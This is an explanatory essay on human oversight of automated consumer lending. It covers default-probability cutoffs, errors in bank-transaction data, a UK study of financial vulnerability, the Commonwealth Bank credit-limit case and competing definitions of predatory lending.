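# Human oversight of automated credit decisions: which lending choices should stay with people

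## How an automated credit decision is made

Consumer credit is money that a lender advances to a person for household use, such as a credit card balance, a personal loan, an instalment plan at a shop, or a cash advance a few days before payday. Before lending, the lender has to judge whether the applicant will repay. Lenders long based this judgment on acquaintance and a loose notion of the applicant's "character". The book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* (2025) recounts that lenders began using statistics in the 1930s to link applicants' attributes to their risk of default. Computers later made it practical to do these calculations for every application, and software now decides most small consumer loans without human review.

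An automated credit decision is one that software makes without a person deciding the case. Over roughly the past decade, many lenders have also begun to use transaction data, the dated record of payments into and out of a bank account or a merchant's sales account. With a live feed of this data, a lender can score a customer in seconds, even before the customer has asked for credit. A single loan involves several decisions, and mistakes in them have different consequences, so it is hard to give one answer about whether people should oversee the whole process.

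### The choices inside a lending decision

| Choice | What the lender's system estimates | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom to invite | Who will respond, and how much revenue they will bring | Before any application |
| Whether to approve | The chance of default | On application, or in advance for an offer |
| How much to lend | The largest sum with an acceptable expected loss | With the approval |
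| At what price | The fee or interest rate that covers losses and leaves a profit | With the approval |
| For how long | A repayment schedule that the borrower is likely to keep | With the approval |
| Whether to raise the limit | How the customer has used and repaid credit so far | During the life of the account |
| How to treat a borrower in difficulty | Who will recover, and which arrangement will bring in most | After a missed payment or a warning sign |

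These choices call for different predictions. The US deposit insurer's card-lending manual (FDIC, 2024), which dates back to March 2007, describes response scores, which rank people by how likely they are to accept an offer, and revenue scores, which rank new accounts by the income they are expected to bring in their first 12 months. It also lists separate scores for applications, the behavior of existing accounts, collection and the recovery of bad debts. A revenue score draws on factors such as heavy card use and revolving balances, which are debts a customer carries from month to month. A lender may therefore want to invite people who tend to carry debt, up to the point where the risk of default outweighs the revenue. Neither the response score nor the revenue score measures whether the credit would benefit the customer.

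### One small loan, from bank feed to phone

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker needs $600 for a car repair and opens a lending app. The loan has a flat fee of $80, so she would repay $680 in three monthly instalments of about $227.

The app first needs the applicant's consent to read her bank account. She picks her bank, logs in through a data aggregator (a company that carries account records from banks to lenders) and agrees to share her records. She may have to do this for each account, and again whenever the connection lapses. An essay in Fintech Takes, a newsletter on financial technology, blames this process for the slow spread of lending based on bank data. The essay promotes the data company Spinwheel.

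The lender then receives a long list of payments, each with a date, an amount and a short description. Software sorts them into categories such as wages, rent, groceries and loan repayments, mostly by matching the names of payers and shops and finding recurring amounts. A mistake here, such as counting a transfer between two of her own accounts as wages, carries through to every later step.

The software uses the sorted list to estimate what she earns and spends. Her employer pays her $1,150 every second Friday, which makes 26 payments a year, or about $2,490 a month. Each month she spends $950 on rent, $210 on bills, $180 on repayments for an older loan, and an average of $700 on food, fuel and everything else, which leaves about $450.

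The model then estimates the probability of default, which is the chance that she will fail to repay as agreed. Lenders fit such a model to earlier loans, looking for patterns that preceded repayment problems. Knowledge at Wharton quotes Ken Rees of the lender Elevate as saying that one clue is whether a borrower withdraws all of a paycheck at once or moves some of it to savings. According to the FDIC manual, the modeler building a conventional scorecard normally takes at least 1,000 past accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applicants, finds the attributes that separate good accounts from bad, and gives each attribute points. The modeler has to assume how the rejected applicants would have repaid, since nobody knows. The lender also decides what counts as "bad"; a payment 90 days late is a common definition.

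A score by itself only ranks people. To turn that rank into a probability of default, lenders use a table of past default rates for each band of scores, which VantageScore (2015), a US developer of credit scores, calls a "PD map". If the table gives 9% for the warehouse worker, about nine of every 100 earlier borrowers with records like hers failed to repay.

Affordability is a separate test of whether she can repay without hardship or further borrowing. Her instalment would take half of the $450 she has left each month, so she passes, but without much room.

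A borrower can do well on either of the two measures and badly on the other. A lender that collects by automatic debit on payday is paid before the borrower's other bills, so she may have a very low probability of default even while she falls behind on electricity or takes a second loan to replace the money. Someone with a comfortable income may still default, for instance after losing a job. The law partly reflects this distinction. Under US rules, as set out in the OCC's *Credit Card Lending* (a handbook from the regulator of national banks), a card issuer must consider whether the consumer can make the minimum payments, given income or assets and existing debts, before opening an account or raising a limit. This is a fairly low standard, because a person can make minimum payments for years and hardly reduce the debt. The proposal for the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which *Artificial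 Intelligence and Financial Services* discusses, went further and named the consumer's own interest as the purpose of the assessment.

### The approval rule

The lender now compares what it stands to gain with what it stands to lose. With p for the probability of default, lending pays on average when

(1 − p) × margin > p × loss on default

The margin is what the lender earns if the borrower repays. The loss on default is what it forfeits if she does not. Leave out the cost of funds and processing, and assume that a defaulter pays nothing back. The margin in the example is then $80 and the loss $600, and solving for p gives the break-even point:

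p = margin ÷ (margin + loss) = 80 ÷ 680 = 11.8%

The warehouse worker's 9% risk of default is below the cutoff. The lender's expected gain on her loan is 0.91 × 80 − 0.09 × 600, or about $19. If an applicant's risk were 15%, the lender would expect to lose $22, and the software would decline the loan.

The formula leaves out the consequences for the borrower. On 100 loans like hers, the lender expects nine defaults and a profit of roughly $1,900. The formula gives the same answer whether default means an awkward month for those nine people or the loss of their homes. The lender accounts for affordability only if it tests for it separately.

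The break-even point also depends on the price of the loan. A fee of $120 raises it to 120 ÷ 720, or 16.7%, so a lender that charges more can accept riskier people. The increase in acceptable risk is somewhat smaller in practice, because larger instalments are harder to meet and p tends to rise with the fee. Halving both the loan and the fee leaves the break-even point unchanged but halves the sum at stake, which is one reason to start a new customer on a small loan.

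Once the software has approved the loan and set its terms, the phone shows a sum, a fee, the repayment dates and a button. The applicant typically doesn't see the 9% or the 11.8% cutoff. If the lender had declined, US law would have required it to give her specific reasons or tell her that she could ask for them.

Lenders describe their practice much as the formula does. Block (2025), the company behind Cash App and the payment firm Square, told investors that it maps every customer and every loan to an expected loss and sets its threshold to maximize "variable profit dollars". In its simulation of a downturn, the threshold becomes stricter. Dave (2026), a cash-advance company, called credit performance "an input, not an output, to maximize gross profit dollars" on an earnings call. Applying the rule correctly can therefore lead to more defaults. After changing its fees in early 2025, Dave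 raised its lending limits and accepted a one-time increase in its loss rate. Dave's *What is CashAI?* reports that the gain in revenue far outweighed this increase. The margin in such a business also includes fees on later loans, so a lender may sensibly risk a loss on a first advance to someone who is likely to come back.

### What a live feed adds to a credit file

A credit bureau compiles its file largely from what lenders report, such as debts, missed payments, the length of a person's credit history and recent applications. It updates the file when it receives a new report. A bank feed shows a lender the money moving in and out of a customer's account. Jason Gross of the card company Petal told Knowledge at Wharton that a lender with this access can see almost at once when a customer's pay stops arriving, while a credit score typically changes only after a late or missed payment.

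Block makes the same argument for whole populations. It told investors that US card delinquencies nearly doubled between 2021 and 2024 while the average traditional score barely moved. Block claims that its own data and models let it approve 38% more Cash App customers and 63% more Square sellers than traditional scores alone would, with the same loss rate. These are the company's own figures, prepared for prospective investors. They are some evidence that transaction data improve the estimate of p, but hardly any evidence about affordability, because the loss rate measures the lender's losses.

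The feed also has gaps, since it covers only the accounts the customer chose to link and shows a debt to another lender only as an outgoing repayment. This may be why the lenders in the Wharton piece still relied heavily on traditional credit information and used bank records as a supplement.

Fresh data matter most when loans are short. Block's consumer loans last about 21 days on average, so it lends the same money about 17 times a year and makes a new decision each time. Dave's advances last about 12 days, and the company can tell within weeks whether a change to its model or its fees has worked. Lenders can quickly find errors that end in default when loans are this short, but their loss figures don't capture borrowers who repay on time by going without something else.

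### Applications, and offers that nobody asked for

A customer who applies for credit has a need, requests a specific sum and waits for an answer. In an unprompted offer, the lender's system has already scored the customer and sends a message that includes an amount. The approval rule can be identical in both cases, but with an unprompted offer the lender first chooses whom to invite, and the customer may not have been thinking about borrowing. Products on the market in 2025 and 2026 fall at various points between the two.

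Dave offers cash advances to people who connect a bank account to its app. Its model, CashAI, uses up to 24 months of past transactions, plus near real-time updates, to produce a risk score. The score determines whether the customer can get credit through Dave's partner banks, and how much. The fee is 5% of the advance, with a minimum of $5 and a maximum of $15. For a $100 advance with a $5 fee, if defaulters repaid nothing, the break-even default rate would be 5 ÷ 105, or 4.8%, well below the rate for the car repair loan.

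Cash App Borrow is a similar product. Block put its average loan at under $100 in March 2025. Block rechecks eligibility before each new loan. According to Block's *Inside Cash App Borrow* (2026), the company also watches for repeat borrowing that may indicate financial stress, warns the customer and sometimes pauses access. The same document gives a repayment rate above 97%. Block looks for signs of stress despite this rate, which suggests that it does not take repayment as proof that its customers are coping.

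Merchants usually receive an offer of finance before they apply for it. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, reviews the sellers on its clients' platforms every day and prequalifies some of them without being asked. A seller needs at least three months of payment history and average sales of 1,000 a month in local currency. In Stripe's worked example, the seller receives 20,000, owes a flat fee of 2,000, and gives up 15% of each sale until it has repaid the full 22,000. If sellers that failed repaid nothing, the lender would break even at a failure rate of 9.1% (2,000 ÷ 22,000). If they failed after repaying half, or 11,000, the lender would lose only 9,000 on each, and the break-even rate would double to 18.2%. The lender can therefore accept riskier customers when it takes repayments out of sales before the seller receives the money.

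An unused Stripe offer expires after 30 days, and Stripe can email the seller a refreshed one. A seller who has repaid about 80% becomes eligible for further finance and may get an email about that too. Stripe's *Marketing your Capital program* requires participating platforms to tell every eligible seller about an available offer. *Square Expands Access to Capital, Financing More Sellers with Innovative, Tech-Powered Underwriting* (Raj, 2026) describes models at Square that can assess a business within its first five days of taking payments, though these newer offers are smaller and shorter than the standard loan, which averages nearly $10,000. An offer is not yet an approval, because Stripe reviews the application after the seller has chosen an amount. Its documentation does not specify whether a person or a program does the reviewing.

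A customer who uses credit at checkout is formally applying for it, even though the payment page prompts the application. Affirm requires a new application for each purchase and decides immediately, based on the purchase, the customer's credit history and their past payments to Affirm. In January 2026, the company announced that it had also begun using account balances and cash-flow trends for cardholders who have linked a bank account or keep one with Affirm. It presents the change both as more responsible lending and as a way to enable more spending. In early results, customers whose purchasing power rose because of the new data saw an average increase of about 12%.

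### Where people already stand

Lenders automated routine decisions on small consumer loans decades ago. Fintech Takes attributes this to cost. A lender that paid someone to spend significant time on a $2,000 instalment purchase or a $5,000 personal loan would lose its profit on the loan, so lenders kept staff for exceptions and large sums. The essay adds that relationships and on-the-ground assessments still matter in business lending. Payment platforms may also involve a person when the product is larger. For its term loans to merchants, Shopify has had an adviser write to the applicant for financial documents. For mortgages in the United States, a program such as Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter typically produces a recommendation, and an underwriter checks the documents behind it.

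When software makes the first assessment, it can send a case to a person before the decision takes effect, which is called referral. According to the FDIC, some banks set a range of scores in which applicants get an additional judgmental review. The lender in the car repair example might refer everyone with a probability of default between 10% and 14%, a range around its break-even point.

An override is a person's decision that departs from the model's recommendation, in either direction. Regulators monitor overrides because personal discretion can reintroduce discrimination. An undated answer on the trade site BankersOnline repeats a rumor that US examiners look more closely at lenders whose staff override more than 10% of scores. The site itself describes this as word on the street, so it is weak evidence for the figure.

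"Human in the loop" is a much looser term. It may mean someone who decides each referred case, someone who monitors the system and can stop it, or the people who wrote its rules. Ryan Dew of the payments company Thredd leans toward the last meaning in PYMNTS's *How Thredd Says AI Turns Every Transaction Into a Credit Signal*, where he describes people as designing the system but not necessarily watching the transactions. Under that meaning, a lender could claim a human in the loop for a loan that nobody looked at. Dew's company has an interest in automation, and his remarks are better evidence of how vendors use the phrase than of what lenders do.

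The same caution applies to forecasts of how far banks will automate credit decisions. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, 76% of whom expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software to banks, carried out the research with FT Longitude. The survey counts conventional predictive models as AI, along with chatbots and agents, and 299 of the 300 banks already used some form of AI in credit and risk decisions. The 76% figure is therefore of little use in estimating how many loans a person will still see. The survey's finding that 42% of the banks had no defined "kill switch" for a model that crosses preset limits is more relevant to oversight. If that is roughly right, many banks would have trouble providing even the person who monitors the system and can stop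 it.

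## How transaction data can misrepresent a borrower

A model can misread a borrower, meaning it draws a wrong inference about their situation, even when its data is accurate. For example, a bank feed may list every payment correctly, and the lender's software may infer that the customer has a steady job when she lost that job last week.

Wrong data are a separate problem. If a data aggregator attaches a stranger's account to the warehouse worker's application, correcting the record also fixes the decision. A default does not always mean that the lender misread the borrower, either. The lender in the car repair example expected nine in every 100 such borrowers to default. If the warehouse worker breaks her leg a month after taking the loan and defaults, that estimate may still have been sound. The lender should be judged on whether it had an accurate picture of her on the day it decided.

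Discrimination means treating people worse because of a characteristic such as sex or disability. It is indirect when a lender applies a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason. A lender can do this even if it judges every applicant accurately. Misjudgment and discrimination overlap when a model makes more mistakes about one group than another. *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and AI for the Disadvantaged*, a study of British bank records by Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos, gives one reason this happens: a modeler reduces the total error most by fitting the majority, so smaller groups often end up with more errors.

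A misreading can also make a borrower look worse off than they are. The lender then rejects someone who would have repaid, and rarely learns of the mistake.

### One payment with two possible meanings

Suppose a customer's employer pays her three salaries of $2,400 and one payment of $7,200 over three months. The total is $14,400, so software that averages the deposits by month puts her income at $4,800 a month. She spends $1,900 a month and has no other savings. The lender is considering a $3,000 loan with a flat $400 fee, repaid in 12 monthly instalments of about $283.

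If the $7,200 is a bonus, she can afford this loan. Her salary continues, she has $500 left each month to cover the instalment, and she has the $7,200 in reserve. The estimate of her income is still wrong, since she earns $2,400 in an ordinary month, and a lender that sized its loans by the average might offer her twice as much as it should.

If the $7,200 is severance pay, her salary has stopped. Her spending and the instalment come to $2,183 a month, so the money runs out in the fourth month with nine of the 12 instalments still due. Unless she has found work by then, she will have to default, borrow again or cut her spending sharply.

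On the day the payment arrives, the account looks the same whether the payment is a bonus or final pay. A better statistic, the median of the four payments, gives $2,400, which is right for the customer with the bonus but $2,400 too high for the customer who has lost her job. A live feed shows that her pay has stopped only after a payday passes without a deposit. Until then, her balance may be higher than it has been for months, and a system that sends unprompted offers to customers with healthy accounts could easily send her one. The payment's description may show that it is final pay if the employer's payroll software labels it that way, but otherwise someone has to ask her.

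In this situation, a model's estimate can match the average default rate but be far off for every individual customer. For example, 100 customers with this pattern might include 80 who received a bonus, of whom 4% would default, and 20 who received severance pay, of whom 40% would default. The overall default rate would be 11.2%, just below the break-even point of 11.8% (400 ÷ 3,400). A well-calibrated model would give all 100 customers a risk of 11.2%, so the software would approve them all, including the 20 whose risk is 40%.

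If we again assume for simplicity that defaulters repay nothing, the lender would expect to earn $264 on each customer with a bonus and lose $960 on each customer with severance pay. Lending to all 100 would bring in about $19 per customer. If the lender could tell the groups apart and refuse the second, it would make about $211 per customer. Finding out which group a customer belongs to is therefore worth up to $192 per case to the lender, before counting any harm to the borrowers. On a $600 loan with the same proportions, it would be worth only $38, which is one reason lenders may not bother to ask when the loan is small.

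### Hidden accounts and mislabeled payments

Gaps in a bank feed can make a borrower look better or worse off than she is. She may keep savings at another bank, owe money to a relative, or send $700 a month for rent to a partner who pays the landlord. In the last case, her account may show no rent payments.

Kim and colleagues used data from a UK lender that makes loans of about £500 to £1,000, mostly to public-sector workers, and checks affordability through the applicant's current account. They counted an applicant as unable to absorb an unexpected £100 bill if the median balance was under £100 in more than half of the months, and 48.3% of applicants fell into this group. The researchers could not see savings accounts, but they argue that applicants probably had little in them, because only 4% showed any payments into savings or investments. This seems reasonable for the applicants as a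 whole, but it is weaker for any one of them, since a person with untouched savings elsewhere would show no such payments.

Sorting the payments introduces further errors. The lender used an outside company's algorithm to put each payment into one of 56 categories, and the researchers added their own rules. To separate wages from other income, they excluded amounts under £100 and multiples of £10, which they took to be mostly small transfers from friends and family. Read literally, the rule would record no salary for someone who earns exactly £1,500 a month, although the money would still count as other income. Rules like this are hard to avoid and may work well for most people, but they fail some groups more than others. People with informal or hand-paid wages are probably more likely to receive round sums.

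The definition of income matters as much as the sorting. The study's measure of total income included loans received, but its measure of disposable income excluded them. A lender would need to exclude them too when it tests affordability. Otherwise a person who borrows £500 every month to get by would appear to earn £500 a month more than she does, and borrowing more would make her appear able to afford more debt.

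Gambling may cause a similar problem. Kim and colleagues found that people who gambled more tended to have higher disposable income, with a correlation of 0.403 in their later slides on the study. They took this to mean that gamblers often bet money left over after their fixed costs. However, their formula for disposable income subtracts fixed costs and groceries but not gambling losses, and it appears to count winnings as non-salary income, so part of the correlation may come from the formula. A lender using the same measure could mistake a run of wins for spare income.

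A correctly labelled transaction can still lead to a wrong conclusion. The researchers identified disabled applicants by looking for disability benefits, but a carer may receive these benefits on behalf of someone else. They suggest this is why being a carer and having a disability coincided so often in their data.

Measuring the error in an income estimate requires comparing it with payslips or tax records for the same people. The share of transactions that the software labels correctly is a poor substitute. The UK dataset averages about 1,800 transactions per applicant, and someone paid monthly might have only one or two dozen wage payments among them. Software could label 98% of transactions correctly and still miss every wage payment. A low loss rate doesn't show that the estimates are accurate either, because borrowers can repay loans approved on the wrong figures.

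### Loans never made, and conditions that change

Lenders learn about default from loans they have made, so the model's training data depend on earlier decisions about whom to accept. Suppose 1,000 people with irregular incomes applied to a lender, and its staff accepted only the 200 who could show savings. Ten of these defaulted, or 5%. If the modeler's data omit savings, the model will associate irregular income with a 5% risk of default. But if 20% of the 800 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the true rate for all 1,000 is 17%, well above the 11.8% cutoff. When the lender replaces its staff with the model, it will approve people who resemble the old customers in the data but lack the savings that made those customers safe.

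A lender can also refuse people who would have repaid. If it has always refused people in their first month at a new job, it has no record of how they repay, and a new model fitted to its old loans will not correct the refusals. Approving a small random share of the people it would normally reject gives the lender better evidence than assuming how they would have repaid, though it expects some of these loans to go bad. The UK study avoids part of this problem because it covers applicants whether or not they received a loan, but it provides little evidence about people who would never apply to such a lender.

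A model fitted to a fair sample can go wrong later if the economy changes. This can happen in two ways, which call for different checks. In the milder case, the model still ranks people correctly, but the default rate for each score has risen. If a downturn raised the rate for people with the warehouse worker's score from 9% to 14%, the lender would lose about $15 on each such loan, but a test of the ranking alone might not reveal the problem. Block claims that US card delinquencies rose sharply while credit scores barely moved, which would be a national example if correct.

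In the more serious case, the behavior that used to separate good borrowers from bad ones no longer indicates the same thing. During the pandemic, many lenders let customers pause their repayments, so a recent record without missed payments became weaker evidence that a borrower was coping. Government support also made some borrowers' accounts look healthy when their jobs were less secure. Kim and colleagues cite a survey by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (the regulator of consumer lending) in which the number of adults with low financial resilience rose by 3.5 million between March and October 2020. A model built on 2019 data would have been assessing a rather different population by that autumn.

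The results come from an unusual period, since the lender's data cover people who applied in the two years before February 2022. Testing a model on other applicants from those two years can show that it works for new people, but not that it would work in a different economy. To show that, a lender has to fit the model to one period and test it on a later one, preferably one that includes an economic shock.

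### What bank records reveal about financial strain

Transaction data can still reveal a great deal, and the UK study is good evidence of this. Kim and colleagues had more than 180 million transactions from about 100,000 applicants and kept the people with at least six months of complete records and ten transactions a month. According to the 2023 version of the study, 74% of the applicants were women and only 15% owned their homes. The group was probably under more strain than the general population, so the rates below may not be typical of UK borrowers.

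The researchers defined six signs of vulnerability:

| Sign | Definition | Share of applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overdraft | Overdrawn for at least a day in more than half of the months | 67.4% |
| Little protection against a shock | Median balance under £100 in more than half of the months | 48.3% |
| Returned direct debits | At least one a month on average | 28.3% |
| Gambling | £100 or more a month on average | 20.2% |
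| Little disposable income | £100 a month or less on average | 11.6% |
| Insolvency | Any payment to a debt management or insolvency firm | 4.0% |

Kim and colleagues then tried to predict such signs of strain from over 100 measures of how people earned, spent and borrowed, using a conventional statistical model (logistic regression) and two machine-learning methods. They scored each model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person with the sign above a randomly chosen person without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The scores ranged from 0.756 to 0.911, with the machine-learning methods ahead. Because the signs and the predictors come from the same stretch of account history, these scores show how well spending habits indicate present strain, not how well they forecast who will get into trouble next year.

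Even a model that scores near the top of this range can misjudge many individuals. Suppose it catches 80% of the people who have returned direct debits and clears 80% of those without them, which would be consistent with an AUC of about 0.88. Among 1,000 applicants, 283 have returned debits and the model flags 226 of them. It also flags 143 of the remaining 717, so nearly four in ten flags are wrong. This error rate may be acceptable if a flag leads to a friendly message about budgeting, but much less so if it leads to a refusal.

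Models could also predict from the same records whether an applicant was female, had a child or had a disability, even though nobody had entered this information. The AUCs ranged from 0.796 to 0.917. The researchers simulated a lender that accepts the 20% of applicants with the best scores, for example those least likely to have a returned debit. They left the protected characteristics out of the model, as lenders normally do, and still found substantial differences in acceptance between groups. The simulation used signs of vulnerability as a stand-in for creditworthiness rather than actual defaults, so it does not measure how unequal real approvals are. But it suggests that deleting a column for sex or disability is not enough to keep that information out of a decision.

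A lender can use a list of vulnerable customers to help them or to exploit them. Kim and colleagues cite early help for struggling customers as a good use of these predictions and targeting by predatory lenders as a bad one. The same model could serve both purposes. If it predicts that a customer's account is about to run out of money, one team might offer a pause on repayments and another a cash advance. Whether the cash advance is predatory depends on its terms and the customer's alternatives. The model's accuracy doesn't determine which offer the customer gets, and a more accurate model makes both uses more effective.

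### The Commonwealth Bank gambling case

A bank can also misread a customer because one part of the bank holds a fact that another part needs. The best-documented example is David Harris, an Australian roofer who earned about A$70,000 a year before overtime. He took out his first Commonwealth Bank credit card in 2014 to pay for dental work in Thailand, according to SBS's *CBA gave gambler card limit increase*, a news report on his evidence to Australia's Royal Commission into banking misconduct.

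By 2015 he was gambling beyond his means. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission's *Concise Statement* (2020) of its case against the bank describes him using up his whole credit limit and then repaying large sums. At first he moved cash advances from the card to his bank account and gambled from there, so the card's records alone would not have shown any betting. Gambling charges first appeared directly on the card in April 2016.

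On October 21, 2016, Harris called the bank about something else, and an employee mentioned that he had conditional approval for a higher limit. He replied that he had a gambling problem and that the bank could "clearly see that I use it for gambling". When she told him he should decline the increase, he said he would take it later, but "I want to sort my gambling stuff out first". The bank made no formal record of this and did not pass it to its credit decision systems. Ten days later it sent him a letter inviting him to apply for a higher limit. In December it sent another, for an increase of $8,000, the largest it offered, which would raise his limit from $27,100 to $35,100.

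Harris met the criteria that ASIC lists for the invitation. He had made regular payments, and they averaged at least 2% of the proposed limit, or $702, a month over six months. A man who uses all his available credit and then repays thousands of dollars at a time passes this test easily. The bank recorded the payments correctly, but they were evidence of a gambling cycle as well as of reliable repayment, and none of the listed criteria concerned what he spent the money on.

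The application form did not correct the picture either. The bank had filled it in beforehand, and Harris ticked boxes to confirm, among other things, that his job paid at least $106,000 a year and that he had at least $1,053 left each month for repayments. The second figure is exactly 3% of the new limit, which suggests that the bank calculated it from the credit on offer and not from his finances. It made no further inquiries and approved the increase on January 20, 2017. Asking the customer can resolve an ambiguity like the severance payment, but asking him to tick a box beside the qualifying answer is unlikely to help.

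Harris kept up the repayments for months by working six or seven days a week, sometimes for long stretches without a rest day, and by using gambling wins and a loan from his employer. He became depressed and anxious and needed medication to sleep. In August 2017 he missed a minimum payment of $699, a rate at which he would have needed almost 138 years to clear the balance. Until he missed that payment, a system that assessed customers by their repayments would have had little evidence that the increase was a mistake.

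The Royal Commission's Interim Report, as quoted in Financial Counselling Australia's *FCA Submission re Gambling to Royal Commission* (2019), describes Harris as "reaching out to his bank for help" before it offered him more credit. The agreed facts in the later court case show a request for help a little less clearly, since he had called about another matter and wanted to keep the offer open. This made the employee's position harder, and Murphy (2020), the judge in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, accepted that she could reasonably have seen little cause for concern.

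Views also differ on when the bank should have known. Banking Day's *Customers' gambling woes prompt credit card re-think for CBA* reports that a lawyer assisting the Commission said the bank "perhaps ought to have been aware earlier". Murphy found no evidence that the bank should have known before the call, and ASIC did not claim that the bank had a general duty to monitor his transactions. Yet between April 2015 and January 2017 Harris spent about $271,820 through his accounts and cards at the bank, most of it on gambling. He spent roughly $12,500 a month, against take-home pay of about $4,600 before overtime, although some of the money was winnings that he bet again. He would have exceeded the researchers' threshold of £100 a month immediately. The bank had evidence of his gambling in its payment records, and later from Harris himself, but used neither in the decision.

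Murphy attributed the breach to one employee's failure to report the call and saw no evidence of a systemic failure. But he also wrote that the case pointed to a lack of proper systems, because the bank's procedures had no formal provision for customers who disclosed a gambling problem. The second explanation is more useful for thinking about oversight. The bank had approved 71,800 applications from pre-assessed customers in the three months before it raised Harris's limit. With that many approvals, a warning that depends on one person remembering to pass it on will sometimes get lost. ASIC's *CBA ordered to pay $150,000 for credit limit increase* (2020) likewise reports that the bank admitted its systems for handling such disclosures were inadequate. Australia has since banned unsolicited offers of this kind.

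The court did not find that the extra credit caused Harris's gambling, which had begun well before and was already out of control at the old limit. But the extra credit did let him gamble another $8,000 beyond his means. The bank eventually forgave $24,090 of his debt.

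## When a well-timed loan offer is predatory

The judge in the Commonwealth Bank case blamed one employee's lapse, not a plan to exploit David Harris, but many people would still call the bank's offer to him predatory. Whether they are right depends on the definition. Some common definitions are based on the lender's intentions, which are hard to identify when software picks the customer, the amount and the day of the offer.

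### Four definitions

The clearest cases involve deception. In Malawi, the phone company Airtel offers small loans called Kutchova through its mobile money service. Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2023) report in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* that the published terms gave a late fee of 2.5% every 15 days, but borrowers paid 12.5% once the loan was overdue and another 10% after 15 more days. A text message gave them the true figure 22 hours before the deadline, when they already owed the money. A definition based on deception covers this loan, but not one from a lender that explains every fee correctly to a customer who is about to lose the income she needs to pay them.

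Other definitions are based on the contract's terms. *Predatory mortgage lending* (Bond, Musto and Yılmaz, 2008) quotes the US Government Accountability Office's description of predatory loans as having "terms and conditions that ultimately harm borrowers". US laws against predatory mortgages are meant to identify such loans by features that the borrower can see when she signs, such as a large final payment on a high-interest loan. An inspector can check for these features without knowing anything about the borrower. But the same terms can help one borrower and ruin another, so the contract alone can't show whether a loan is predatory.

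A high price is also an unreliable sign of predatory lending. Morgan, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argued in *Defining and Detecting Predatory Lending* (2007) that small loans cost more per dollar than large ones because each loan has fixed costs. A typical payday loan at the time cost $15 per $100 for two weeks, or 390% a year. Morgan thought fixed costs or weak competition might partly explain that price.

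Regulators also look at whom a lender pursues. *Protecting Consumers from Predatory Lenders*, a law journal article, describes New York's case against the mortgage lender Delta. The state's attorney general alleged that Delta lent based on people's home equity rather than their ability to repay, and repeatedly refinanced borrowers in default for even higher fees. Investigators noted that the locations of its loans closely matched the Brooklyn and Queens census tracts where at least 80% of residents belonged to minorities. Delta settled the case. In *Request for Information on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial intelligence*, written for the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, Williamson (2024) cites research showing that, nationally, some Black neighborhoods have three times as many payday loan stores per head as white ones.

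A lender can reach people who are short of money by choosing where to put a store, but a bank feed is more precise because it lets the lender pick out a particular person on the day they are short. Targeting alone doesn't make a loan bad, though, since a credit union could seek out the same people to offer them cheaper loans.

Economists tend to define predatory lending by the borrower's prospects when she agrees to the loan. Morgan defines it as lending that reduces the borrower's welfare. Musto told Knowledge at Wharton that he and his colleagues mean a loan that "reduces your expected welfare", made by a lender who knows something extra about how it will turn out. The word "expected" matters because luck affects the outcome of a loan, however sensible or reckless it was.

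*Quantifying the Economic Cost of Predatory Lending* (Stein, 2001) endorses the view of Edward Gramlich, then a Federal Reserve governor, that predatory lending should have no final definition. An open standard is harder for lenders to design around, but it is less useful for automated offers, where somebody has to decide in advance what the software may send and what to measure afterwards. A workable definition for automated offers is that an offer is predatory if it leaves the borrower worse off in expectation and she accepts it because she lacks information, alternatives or time. The first condition comes from the economists' definition, and the second keeps the part of deception and targeting that explains why she accepts.

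### Why anyone accepts a harmful loan

A borrower who understands her situation should turn down a loan that she expects to make her worse off. Morgan argues that a lender can get her to accept a harmful loan by misleading her about her future income. In his model, a household has no income today and gets paid later, so it borrows to even out its spending. The lender can spend money to persuade the household that its pay will be higher than it will be, and the household then borrows rationally, given that false belief.

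As an invented example, suppose a woman will earn $2,000 next month, can borrow at 10%, and is willing to spend half of her next pay on repayment. She borrows $909 and repays $1,000. If the lender convinces her that she will earn $3,000, she borrows $1,364 and owes $1,500. She still earns $2,000, so she has $500 left to live on instead of $1,000. The lender's interest rises from $91 to $136, so the lender profits from the deception if it costs less than $45.

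She is clearly worse off than with the smaller loan. Whether she is worse off than with no loan depends on how badly she needed money today. For an unprompted offer, no loan seems the more natural comparison, because she might not have borrowed without the message.

Morgan then tested whether payday lending fits his definition, using US household surveys from 1995 and 2001, before and after payday lending spread. He focused on households that might be easier to mislead, such as those without a college degree or with uncertain income. By 2001, both groups were 14 to 15 percentage points less likely to have been denied credit if their state allowed payday loans of any size. They were no more likely to have missed a debt payment, and those with uncertain income were nine points less likely. Morgan concluded that payday lending did not look predatory.

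This is weak evidence, although the definition is still useful. Only 3% of the households lived in states with unlimited payday loans. The Center for Responsible Lending, a US group that campaigns against high-cost loans, objected that Morgan had classed North Carolina as a state without payday lending when it had at least 500 stores. The New York Fed has since removed the report from its series at Morgan's request. His measure of harm is also narrow, since a household can keep up its debt payments by going without other things.

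In Bond and colleagues' model, a lender can make a predatory loan without lying. The borrower understands the contract and knows the average odds for people like her, but the lender also has a private forecast of her future income. Bond and colleagues argue this is realistic because more than half of US subprime mortgages in 2006 came from lenders with at least 5% of the market, or over 250,000 loans each. A lender with that much experience may predict a borrower's chances better than she can.

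The paper's main case is a homeowner who cannot make this year's payment. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she has $20,000. If she defaults now, she loses the house but keeps the money. The lender offers to refinance if she hands over the $20,000. She knows that 70% of people in her position recover, and keeping the house would be worth $50,000 to her after all later payments. To her, the offer has an expected gain of 0.7 × 50,000 − 20,000, or $15,000. But if the lender can see that she is among the 30% who won't recover, it knows she will pay $20,000 and lose the house anyway. Consumer advocates call this "phantom help". By the paper's test, the loan is predatory because she would decline it if she had the lender's information.

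She accepts because most people who get such an offer benefit from it, so the theory doesn't assume that borrowers are gullible. An offer can be good for customers on average and still be predatory toward those the lender has privately identified as likely to fail. Consumer education can therefore do only so much, since a borrower can understand every term and still not know how the lender expects her to fare.

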